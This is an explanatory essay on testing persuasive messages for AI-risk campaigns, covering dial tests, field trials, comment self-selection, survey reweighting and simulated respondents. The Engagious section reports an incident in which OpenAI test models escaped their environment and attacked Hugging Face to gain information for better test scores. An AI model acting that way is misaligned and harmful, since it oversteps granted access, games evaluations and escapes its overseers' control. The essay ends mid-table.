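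Graham and Coppock tested this by comparing self-reports with randomised experiments. In one test, people read about a Republican politician whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Most Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to vote for him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Another group of participants read the same description either with or without the accusation, and then said how likely they were to support him. The accusation had no detectable effect on Democrats, who had little support to withdraw, but it cost him about two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans. So the self-reports were wrong about both parties. (The paper's *Errata* corrects some numbers but leaves its conclusion alone.)

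Someone who was already worried about AI before reading Wilson's text could easily have ticked "more concerned" to show that they were worried, even if the text hadn't increased their concern. Comments like "this video completely changed my mind" have the same weakness, and they also come from people who chose to write them.

When a survey can't include a comparison group, Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they think now, and then what they would have thought if they hadn't known the information. SurveyMonkey tried both this method and a direct question about change after a new COVID-19 variant appeared. When asked directly, 39% said they had become more concerned, but only 17% showed an increase in concern across the two-question method. People can still guess wrong about what they would have thought, so the method reduces exaggerated reports of change but doesn't replace an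 experiment.

### Engagious' dial tests

A *dial test* can show which sentence of a message wins people over or loses them, which none of these studies can do. Each person in a small group turns a dial up or down while listening. The participants also discuss what they heard, so the message's writers learn some of the reasons for their reactions. But the groups are usually too small to estimate how many people in the country would react the same way.

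Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, in late July and mid-August. Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy campaigns, held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present harms, moved to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed regulations.

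In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to get information that would improve their test scores. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that observers called the incident the first real-world case of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had long feared.

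Engagious says the new account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them, and conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people need something real to picture.

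However, other things besides the incident changed between the rounds. The firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Admitting this first may have disarmed some sceptics. Differences between the participants could also explain part of the improvement, especially in small groups, where one talkative person can sway the discussion.

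The firm's summary doesn't give group sizes or scores, so "sizable" is the firm's own judgement. That judgement could well be right, since a change from disbelief to horror is hard to miss and a firm that regularly listens to focus groups should be able to recognise one. But there was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the incident, and we also don't know whether it lasted beyond the session.

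Participants also don't seem to have heard anyone dispute the account. The firm tested an opposing script, but the weak points it lists are promises about health, food, the economy and education. A critic could have said that the real failure was poor security. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure". That objection offers people a less frightening explanation, though it doesn't make the incident harmless. Given the AI Impacts results, it would be worth testing how people respond to the account when they also hear the objection.

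### How a test result expires

Engagious ran the July and August rounds only a few weeks apart and tested much the same case for regulation in both. If it had stopped after July, it could reasonably have reported that warnings of catastrophe fail with conservatives. In August the same type of warning, with a different example and no executives, apparently worked. So a poor result for "extinction" may be due to the particular example or messenger used.

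The messenger's effect also depends on the audience. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items on 350 Americans. After seeing items from The Economist, CNN and CNBC, about half of participants either newly named AI as a possible cause of human extinction or ranked it higher than before. For two items from Fox News the figure was about 30%. Participants also trusted Fox News less. They came from Prolific, whose members lean liberal, so a conservative audience might have reversed the order. The items also differed in content, so the outlet's name may not explain the difference in effect.

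Public awareness of AI risk also changes over time. Before seeing any news item, 12.3% of the April participants named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, up from 6.9% in the December study. ChatGPT had become famous between the two studies. Part of the rise may come from differences in the samples, since only the December sample included Dutch people, but a message that introduces the idea of dangerous AI adds less when more people have already thought of it.

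Both of Engagious' findings may already be out of date. In September the same three executives backed a slowdown in AI development, which could make their warnings more believable to conservatives or make them look even more like marketing. A fuller investigation of the incident came out in late August, after the second round. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes its finding that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice what its models were doing. A script written now would probably put more blame on the company. The story may also have less effect on people who have heard it before, and most of the August participants hadn't.

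A campaign could check whether a result still holds by including an old script in each new round of testing. Engagious could have played the July script to a random half of the August participants and the August script to the rest. A poor reaction to the July script would have suggested that the rewriting had improved the response. If both scripts had done well, the likelier explanation would have been the news or a more receptive set of participants.

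## Whether message tests predict what people do

Apart from a few petitions, the tests described so far recorded what people said in a survey or a discussion group. Campaigners care more about what people do when a message appears on their phone and nobody is paying them to read it. One of the largest experiments on this comes from climate campaigning.

### A field trial on Facebook

*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement. Its adverts reached more than 350,000 Facebook users within 30 kilometres of Birmingham, Cardiff or Oxford and invited them to register interest in a local talk. The wording was either a polite request or an instruction, such as "don't stand by idly", and the picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. For a week before the talk, each person saw one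 randomly chosen combination of wording and picture, and the researchers compared how many people clicked.

Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests. But the instructions got more clicks, and did best alongside the flood, according to the London School of Economics summary *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). It quotes Shreedhar as saying that asking nicely "backfires". That overstates the result, because the trial compared adverts only with one another. The polite ones may still have brought in people who would not otherwise have heard of the talk.

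Few people clicked on any version. In a blog post about Shreedhar et al. (2026), Glessmer (2026) reports that the best combination had a click rate of 2% in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two.

So few people clicked that the focus groups may have been right about most people's tastes. An instruction could attract 2% of an audience and irritate much of the rest, and counting clicks would measure only the attraction. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found some evidence of such a negative reaction. They gave 3,600 Americans and Britons a description of a campaign's planned outreach. Those told that it aimed to persuade them found it less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, than those told that it aimed to inform them. They were reacting to a description, so a real advert may provoke weaker reactions.

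In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar says that the team couldn't measure who turned up, so nobody knows whether the people who clicked on the adverts attended. Some may have clicked out of curiosity, or to confirm a low opinion of Extinction Rebellion. If the flood adverts attracted more of those people, the polite adverts could have led just as many people to attend.

The trial was about climate change, and the flood picture is the part least likely to carry over to AI. British people have seen floods on the news, and many already connect them with the climate. But Cardiff responded least and Birmingham most, although Cardiff has the higher flood risk. Shreedhar suggests that people respond to a risk only if they know about it and blame it on climate change. AI has no equally familiar picture of disaster, though a real incident, like the one in Engagious' second script, might have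 a similar effect.

Shreedhar also thinks an urgent tone works when it matches the situation shown. If so, giving orders could fail with viewers who don't yet see AI as urgent. The trial didn't test that explanation, but an AI group could run the same comparison on its own adverts.

The mismatch between what people said they liked and what they clicked on is more likely to apply to AI messages, because it has also appeared elsewhere. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested four COVID-19 messages, chosen after people had rated many for persuasiveness. All four made people more willing to follow health advice than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. A comment that a video about AI is "too preachy" also expresses taste, so even if it is sincere and widely shared, it may be a poor reason to expect fewer people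 to act.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Many message tests measure opinions on the assumption that action will follow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that checked this assumption with 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most, the model was instructed to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, nuclear war or facial recognition. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate site.

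The persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also changed opinions, but the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, chats full of facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other approaches, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, the factual approach raised signing the least of the eight approaches, by 16.2 points. The best approach, which let the model combine all the techniques, raised it by 23.7.

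Hackenburg and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each approach's effect on support and its effect on signing. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

Those figures are not decisive. With only eight conditions, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8 could easily produce a result of 0.18. The eight approaches also differed little in how many signatures they won, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. The experiments show that an opinion test can pick the wrong winner, but not that it usually does.

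A much larger body of evidence suggests that message tests usually do predict which messages will change behaviour most. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) covers 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and seven co-authors cited this result as reassurance that surveys can identify the best adverts. Two years later, Hewitt helped to lead the experiments that found no correlation. Both results could be right if conversations with a chatbot, where people can reply, work differently from ordinary adverts.

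A test can rank messages correctly and still give a false idea of how much people will do. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 American climate sceptics read a news article either about climate change or on an unrelated topic. The climate articles raised concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations, but on average they didn't change support for climate policies, plans to live differently or donations of real money. A video about AI could likewise leave viewers more worried but no more likely to write to a lawmaker.

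The best explanation is probably that persuading and mobilising affect different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, so a campaign that wants signatures may gain more by giving those people something specific to do than by improving its argument for the unconvinced. A test that measures only opinion would miss that gain, because supporters may decide to sign without changing their opinion.

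A campaign that wants people to act can test for this by including an action, as Social Change Lab did with its petition, and reporting the result separately for each message. Signing a petition takes little effort, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the actions they measured also required little of people, and the results may not extend to marching or changing a vote.

### How well experts guess

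In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) examined how well a campaigner could do by trusting an experienced communicator instead of testing messages. They ran a randomised experiment to measure how far each of 172 written messages changed opinions on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. Then they asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

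Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade people. The public overestimated how persuadable people were, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals' predictions weren't meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% of the professionals were directly involved in developing messages.

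Part of the failure may be due to the task itself. On average, fewer than 400 people read each message, so the measured effects were imprecise. Also, if two messages work about equally well, nobody can reliably tell which is better.

Experts did better in two other studies:

- *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people, which tested ways to reduce problems such as support for partisan violence. Academics and practitioners both beat the public. Practitioners were better at picking out the most effective methods, and academics at spotting the ones that failed.
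- In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were again more accurate than laypeople, though every group expected bigger effects than the experiment found.

Expert judgement may be good enough to discard weak ideas, but Broockman and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to rely on it when choosing between two decent scripts.

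People can also be too pessimistic about a message's effect. Before their experiment, Tohidi and colleagues asked other Americans how the articles would affect sceptics. Climate advocates wrongly expected no change, and sceptics wrongly expected the articles to make other sceptics more sceptical. Someone who has read several hundred hostile comments on an AI video may make the same mistake and give up on an audience that would have listened.

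### What campaigns' own experiments found

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every relevant test that one firm, Swayable, ran for American campaigns in two election cycles, so unsuccessful tests were not left out. These were 146 experiments on 617 video adverts, with more than 500,000 respondents. Respondents watched either an advert for a Democratic candidate (or against a Republican) or an unrelated public service video, then said how they would vote.

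| Elections | Average effect of an advert | Standard deviation between adverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The differences between adverts are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Adverts that are 50% more effective than average are fairly common, and finding one is well worth the effort for a campaign that reaches millions of people.

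Theories about what makes an advert persuasive did little to predict which adverts would persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues checked features such as anger, testimonials, new facts and the type of messenger, and most that seemed to help in one set of elections didn't in another. The only consistent result was that adverts raters considered "pushy" did more to improve people's view of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they didn't reliably win more votes. This fits the Facebook trial's result but supports it only weakly, because raters often disagreed about which adverts were pushy, and one consistent result out of 39 could be luck.

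The researchers recommend testing the actual adverts during the campaign in which they will run. Their simulations suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on these tests. Four of the eight authors declare a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests. That is a reason for some suspicion about the exact percentage, but the case for testing doesn't depend on it.

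### Scrolling past, forgetting and hearing a reply

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw the whole message because someone had asked or paid them to. Outside a survey, most people can scroll past it. In his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who also worked on the petition experiments, argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is.

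Suppose one video about AI persuades 6% of the people who watch it, but only 5% of those who see the title click. Another persuades 3% and gets 20% to click. For every 10,000 people who see the titles, the first video persuades 30 and the second 60. A survey that made everyone watch would pick the first. (A count of views would pick the second, but only because the more popular video happened to persuade enough of its viewers.)

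Messages can have far smaller effects on real audiences than in surveys. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* restates Hewitt and colleagues' rough estimate that a television advert, once aired, has about one hundredth of its survey effect. At that rate, an advert that moves 1.5% of survey respondents would move 150 people in a million instead of 15,000. The drop is probably less severe for a long YouTube video about AI, because people who choose to watch one are paying more attention than people waiting for an advert to end.

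*What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, by Kalla and Broockman, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from 49 field experiments. In American general elections, campaign contact almost never changed a meaningful number of votes. Voters in those elections usually have a party to guide them, but views on AI are less tied to party, so they may be easier to change.

If every message lost the same proportion of its effect outside the survey, the one that tested best would still be the best choice. Hewitt and colleagues assume that messages do lose the same proportion, and say that to their knowledge nobody has tested this. The assumption could fail if the effects of some messages fade faster than others. For example, a frightening video might do best in a survey taken straight afterwards, while a duller one that explains more might have a larger effect a month later.

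There is little evidence on how long the effects of messages last. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) says researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media may fade quickly after one exposure and build up with repetition. Most of the effect of Scott Alexander's essays on AI lasted a month, but the readers were unusually interested in the subject. The ranking of messages by effectiveness may last longer than the effects themselves. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had retested policy adverts after six months, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again.

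Message tests also leave out opponents' replies, which is a major omission. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support for it about as much as evidence that it works raises support. A campaign for AI regulation could therefore lose much of the support it gained once opponents reply. The review couldn't estimate what happens when people hear several competing messages in real life. Researchers can at least show a random half of a test's participants the best available reply.

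### When to trust a test over the comments

A message test is most useful for choosing between versions of something that a large audience will see. Comments don't reliably show which version works better, because each version reaches different people and commenters are self-selected. The test should randomly assign people to versions, show them the finished advert or video, and measure the outcome the campaign is meant to produce. Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion, as Grow Progress, a firm that sells message tests, concluded after testing four clean-energy adverts that had drawn many reactions. The firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the Facebook trial also gives reason for caution about engagement, because it left the question of attendance unanswered.

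Comparing two adverts can take a larger sample than campaigners might expect. Suppose one advert moves opinion by 1.2 points and another by 1.8. To measure that difference to within 0.6 points on a yes-or-no question, a test would need more than 50,000 people per advert. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, that would cost over $130,000 per advert. Asking people's opinions beforehand can cut the number considerably. A smaller test can still be worth running, since the advert that scores higher is more likely to be the better one, but a narrow win among 1,000 people doesn't establish what persuades the public.

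Neither comments nor ordinary message tests are a good guide to whether people will, months later, do something difficult such as join a march or change their vote over AI. They also don't show how well a message will work after a well-funded opponent replies, or whether it will win over the few hundred committed volunteers that a small movement may need most. Both can also mislead a campaign about people who would never have clicked on the message.

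A campaign can test some of these questions on its real audience. ControlAI has enough traffic to try this, since tens of thousands of people have used its tools to write to lawmakers. It could show each visitor one of two appeals at random, then count how many write, and how many write again when asked three months later.

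## Estimating the response of people who do not comment

Suppose a video warning about AI has 1,000,000 viewers, 2,000 of them comment once each, and 1,400 of the commenters (70%) are hostile. To estimate what all the viewers think, the video's makers need either an assumption about who comments or new data on viewers who didn't.

### What 2,000 comments leave open

Without any assumption about the 998,000 silent viewers, the comments narrow the hostile share of the audience only to between 0.14% (if no silent viewer is hostile) and 99.94% (if all are).

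Ordinary polls also lack the views of people who don't respond, though pollsters rarely report this gap. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) cites work by Dominitz and Manski on a poll with a reported error of about 3%. Once they allowed for uncertainty about the people who hadn't answered, the error was about 49%.

To narrow the range, the makers can assume how much likelier hostile viewers are to comment than other viewers. If the answer is five times, they divide the 1,400 hostile commenters by five, which gives 280, and compare that with the other 600. The hostile share of the audience is then 280 out of 880, or about 32%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

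| Hostile viewers' likelihood of commenting, relative to others | Estimated hostile share of all viewers |
| --- | --- |
| Half as likely | 82% |
| Equally likely | 70% |
| Twice as likely | 54% |
| Five times as likely | 32% |
| Ten times as likely | 19% |

Most viewers are hostile only if hostile viewers are less than about 2.3 times as likely to comment as everyone else. The makers may find this ratio easier to judge than the hostile share itself. If 95% of the comments in the Institute for Family Studies survey were negative (the institute gave no exact figure), people with a negative view of AI were about eight times as likely to comment as people with a positive one. But the ratio could also be below one, for example on a channel whose fans often comment to praise the videos.

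### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how self-selection turns into error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any set of *n* people out of a population of *N*:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

The error is the average opinion among those who responded minus the average in the whole population. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and holding the opinion. σ is the spread of opinion, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a yes-or-no opinion held by a share *p* of people. The formula is an algebraic rewriting of the error, so it requires no assumptions.

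In the five-times case, 32% of viewers are hostile but 70% of commenters are, so the error is 38 percentage points. The middle term is √(998,000/2,000), or about 22.3, and σ is about 0.47, so the correlation is about 0.037.

Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.037 negligible. But if a lottery had picked the 2,000 people, the correlation would typically have been about 0.001, and the middle term multiplies whatever correlation there is by 22. Meng also converts the error into an *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would be about as accurate on average:

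effective sample size ≈ *n*/(*N* − *n*) ÷ ρ²

For the video, this comes to about 1.5, so the 2,000 comments estimate the hostile share about as well as asking one or two randomly chosen viewers would.

Getting more comments wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. If 8,000 people commented and hostile viewers were still five times as likely to do so, 70% of the comments would still be hostile. The middle term would halve, but the correlation would double. Anyone who treated the comments as a random sample would report a margin of error of one point instead of two, around the same wrong estimate. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*.

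Researchers cannot calculate the correlation from the comments alone, because the comments contain no data on people who did not comment. They can sometimes estimate it from a similar case in which the true result later became known. Chooi used the average correlation from a 2016 election survey to correct the same survey's 2024 estimates of Donald Trump's vote in each state. The typical error fell from 13 points to 5.

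A video channel could do something similar. If it surveyed the viewers of one video properly and found that hostile viewers were five times as likely to comment as other viewers, it could apply that ratio to the next video. If 80% of the comments on that next video were hostile, the channel would estimate that 44% of the video's viewers were hostile. This works only if the two videos attract similar commenters, and Chooi warns that the correlation in election surveys could also shift.

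### Reweighting the commenters

Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by *post-stratification*. They divide people into groups, work out the average answer in each group, and weight each average by the group's share of the target population.

Suppose 80% of the video's commenters are men, and that 75% of the men and 50% of the women who comment are hostile. The overall share of hostile commenters is then the original 70%. If the audience is evenly split between men and women, the reweighted figure is the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%. The true figure in the five-times case is 32%, so reweighting by sex removes only about a fifth of the error.

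Reweighting by sex assumes that men who comment have the same opinions as men who don't, and likewise for women. That is unlikely, because the angriest people of each sex are probably the most likely to comment.

Reweighting by something closely tied to both opinion and commenting helps more. Suppose 60% of commenters already thought AI risk was hype, compared with 20% of viewers, and that 90% of those commenters and 40% of the others are hostile. Overall, 70% of commenters are again hostile, but reweighting now lowers the estimate to 50%. The 20% figure is hard to find because, although a channel can get rough figures on its viewers' age and sex, nobody counts how many of them already thought AI risk was hype.

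Pollsters who want to use many traits at once soon run out of people in each group. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* is a way around this. It has three steps:

- Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from all their traits. Where a group has few people, the model pulls its estimate towards those of similar groups.
- Use the model to predict the average answer in every combination of traits.
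- Weight each prediction by the number of people in the population with that combination.

If only three commenters are Scottish women over 65 and all three are hostile, simple post-stratification would treat every viewer in that group as hostile. The model would also use the answers of other women, other Scots and other people over 65.

### The Xbox poll and the vaccine surveys

The best-known success of this method is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, in which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed a poll of 345,858 people who answered questions on their Xbox consoles before the 2012 American presidential election. The sample was 93% male, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. Without adjustment, the answers suggested that Mitt Romney would win by a landslide, but he lost.

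Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 combinations of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and past vote, so there were about two respondents per combination. After the adjustment, their estimate the day before the election was 0.6 points from the result. Half of the state-level errors were under 1.8 points.

Party and past vote probably account for much of this success, because together they predict most people's vote. Wang and colleagues also used interviews with 101,638 people leaving polling stations in 2008 to work out how common each combination was among voters. A video maker has neither predictors this strong nor comparable interview data.

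Language models can fill in some of the missing traits. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used one to infer the age, sex, past vote and current preference of 1,054 users of the social network X from their posts and profiles. After multilevel regression with post-stratification, the estimates showed the correct winner of the 2024 presidential election in all but one of the 50 states and Washington, DC. A campaign could use the same approach to guess its commenters' traits. But the approach can't include viewers who never post, and a campaign has no equivalent of past election results to anchor its estimates.

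Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show the risk of relying on adjustments. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared surveys with official vaccination records. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. Even after weighting, it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021, while a much more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was accurate. In an early version of the paper, Bradley and colleagues calculated that the 250,000 responses were as informative as a random sample of 20 people.

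The survey's designers replied that they had built it to track changes and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, agree that it overestimated vaccination. But by that summer it ranked the states by vaccination rate as accurately as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people would have. A biased sample can do this if the bias is similar everywhere, as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high can still show whether someone has lost weight.

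The best argument for tracking comments over time is that comparisons between videos can be informative if the bias stays constant. If 70% of comments on one video are hostile and 50% on the next, the second video may have been better received, even though neither figure is right. But events can change who responds, which changes the bias. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that events during the 2012 campaign changed the mix of people answering polls more than they changed voting intentions. Most of an apparent swing could come from one side's supporters losing interest in answering. Similarly, a jump in hostile comments after a scandal could come from a few angry newcomers.

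### Reaching the silent viewers

A campaign can collect data from people whether or not they would comment, instead of adjusting the comments. The most direct way is to survey a random sample of the viewers. The platform knows who they are and could invite some of them at random, as could a group that sent the video to its own mailing list. A survey link under the video would not produce a random sample, because viewers would again select themselves. Searching for viewers in a national panel is expensive, because even if all 1,000,000 were American adults, a panel of 100,000 would include fewer than 400 of them.

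Inviting viewers at random doesn't remove self-selection if few of them reply. The Facebook vaccine survey also started from a random sample of users. Suppose the platform invites 2,000 viewers, 400 answer, and 35% of those are hostile. With no assumption about the other 1,600, the hostile share of all 2,000 could be anywhere from 7% to 87%. If hostile viewers were between half and twice as likely to answer as others, that share would be between 21% and 52%.

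Payments and reminders are therefore often a better use of money than more invitations. If 1,200 of the 2,000 answered and 35% of them were hostile, the range for the hostile share of all 2,000 would shrink to between 21% and 61%, without any assumptions about those who did not answer.

A viewer survey still can't show whether the video changed anyone's mind. A campaign that advertises can test this by withholding the advert from a random group. Suppose it could reach 1,000,000 people, shows the advert to a random half, and later counts 300 letters to lawmakers from that half and 200 from the rest. The advert produced about 100 extra letters, give or take 44 for chance. This comparison includes people who would never comment.

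The campaign must compare everyone it tried to reach with everyone it left out. Counting letters only from people who watched the advert to the end would bring back self-selection, because those people were probably more interested to begin with. The campaign also needs a way to match letters to the two groups. Choosing whole towns at random makes this easier, since letters include addresses, but towns differ so much that the campaign would need many of them.

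Withholding the message from some people doesn't work for an ordinary YouTube video that anyone can find, or for a script that nobody has filmed yet. In those cases, a campaign can recruit people from a panel and randomly assign them to see the message or something unrelated. With 1,500 people per group and opinion near 50%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for each group's result and about 3.6 points for the difference between two groups. That is enough to detect a message that moves opinion by six points, but not to tell which of two good adverts works better.

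To make a panel experiment more like real viewing, the researcher could recruit people who already watch science videos, or let participants choose from several titles and record how many pick the one about AI.

### Likes, watch time and clicks

Platforms also collect data on silent viewers. Likes come from more people than comments do, but still only from people who chose to react. If 50,000 of the 1,000,000 viewers like the video and none of them is hostile, the highest possible hostile share falls only from 99.94% to 95%.

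Watch time is better because the platform records it for every viewer. If a third of viewers leave within ten seconds of the word "extinction", and far fewer leave at the same point in the channel's other videos, the video's makers have good reason to look at that passage. But they can't tell from watch time whether those viewers were frightened, unconvinced or bored, or whether the people who watched to the end were angry.

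Click-through rates measure different things depending on what people click. Clicks on a title measure how well it attracts people who haven't yet heard the argument. Clicks on a link to a campaign's letter-writing page are a small step towards action, so they are closer to what most campaigns want. Both include people who don't comment, but neither measures opinion. A platform can make these figures much more useful by randomly showing viewers different titles or links, because the difference in clicks is then due to the wording.

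### Faults in survey panels

Surveys should get as much scrutiny as comments, especially since many of the polls and experiments on AI messages recruit from opt-in panels, where the usual adjustments may not remove the effects of self-selection.

Chooi examined the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 American adults from a panel run by the pollster YouGov. YouGov matched them to the population on traits such as race and sex, but before weighting, the sample still underestimated Trump's share of the vote in every state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas had an effective sample size of 19, meaning they predicted his share about as well as a random sample of 19 people would have. No state's effective sample size was above 22.

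Those figures make polls look worse than they usually are, because pollsters also weight their samples before publishing. An average of 25 polls put Kamala Harris 1.6 points ahead, and Trump won by 1.5, so the average missed the margin by about three points. Weighting AI polls may be harder, because pollsters can check election polls against results every few years but have no comparable check on estimates of how many people fear losing control of AI.

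Some panel members also click through a survey without reading it. If 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, an opinion that 2% of people hold will appear to have nearly 7% support, so polls can greatly exaggerate rare views. In a randomised experiment, the same share of random answers would shrink a true effect of 6 points to 5.4, a much smaller distortion.

Researchers often include questions to identify careless respondents. They should ask these questions, and exclude anyone who fails them, before showing the message, because excluding people afterwards can distort the comparison, just as dropouts can.

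Machine-generated answers may be a worse problem, because a language model can read the message and write a sensible reply. Someone who joins panels for the money could have a model fill in every survey. Suppose models write a fifth of the answers, and a message moves the models' answers by 12 points but real people's by 4. The experiment would measure an effect of 5.6 points, which is 40% too large. A panel that invites its members and checks their identities should be safer than one that anyone can join, though a verified member can still paste questions into a chatbot.

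### Simulated respondents

Some researchers openly ask language models to answer as people of a given age, sex or political party would. These simulated respondents are fast and cost very little, so a campaign could test hundreds of messages on them in an afternoon.

Respondents simulated by language models aren't yet accurate enough to replace a poll. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 comparisons of simulated respondents with real people. In one of them, Chapekis and colleagues gave simulated respondents three recent questionnaires from the American Trends Panel, Pew's regular survey panel. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated share choosing an answer differed from the real share by about 12 percentage points on average. An error of that size could make a 55% majority for stricter AI rules look like a 43% minority.

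Generating more simulated answers doesn't help, for the same reason that collecting more comments doesn't. Hou and Wang give an example in which 45% of real people hold an opinion and the model produces it 50% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

Simulated respondents also behave too much like stereotypes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated answers from four models with real answers to American and international surveys. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method based on their demographics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models made the gaps between groups two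 to four times as large as they really were, and more capable models did no better. A campaign that used simulated respondents to pick one message for conservatives and another for liberals could easily be responding to a difference that doesn't exist.

Models are better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, according to Hou and Wang, and stayed accurate for studies published after its training ended. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. When it predicted an effect of 10 points, the real effect was about 5.6 points on average.

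Choosing between messages is probably harder than that correlation suggests. In a second set of studies, megastudies that each tested many interventions at once, the correlation was only 0.39, though that was about as good as the combined forecasts of experts. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but a model won't have information about events after its training unless it is supplied. Engagious' August script relied on an incident from the month before.

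Simulated respondents are most promising as a supplement to real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies how to split a budget between the two. The researcher has a model predict everyone's answers, asks a random sample of real people the same questions, and uses the differences between the predicted and real answers to correct the predictions. In Hou and Wang's worked example, good predictions make 100 real people as informative as 148 without predictions. The gain may be smaller in practice. One test on a question about diet found a gain of about 14%, and a version that relied too heavily on the model was less precise than the human answers alone.

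### Matching the method to the question and budget

The right method depends mainly on what the campaign needs to decide. The panel costs below assume $2.50 per person, the price Hewitt and colleagues used for advert tests.

| Question | Method | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
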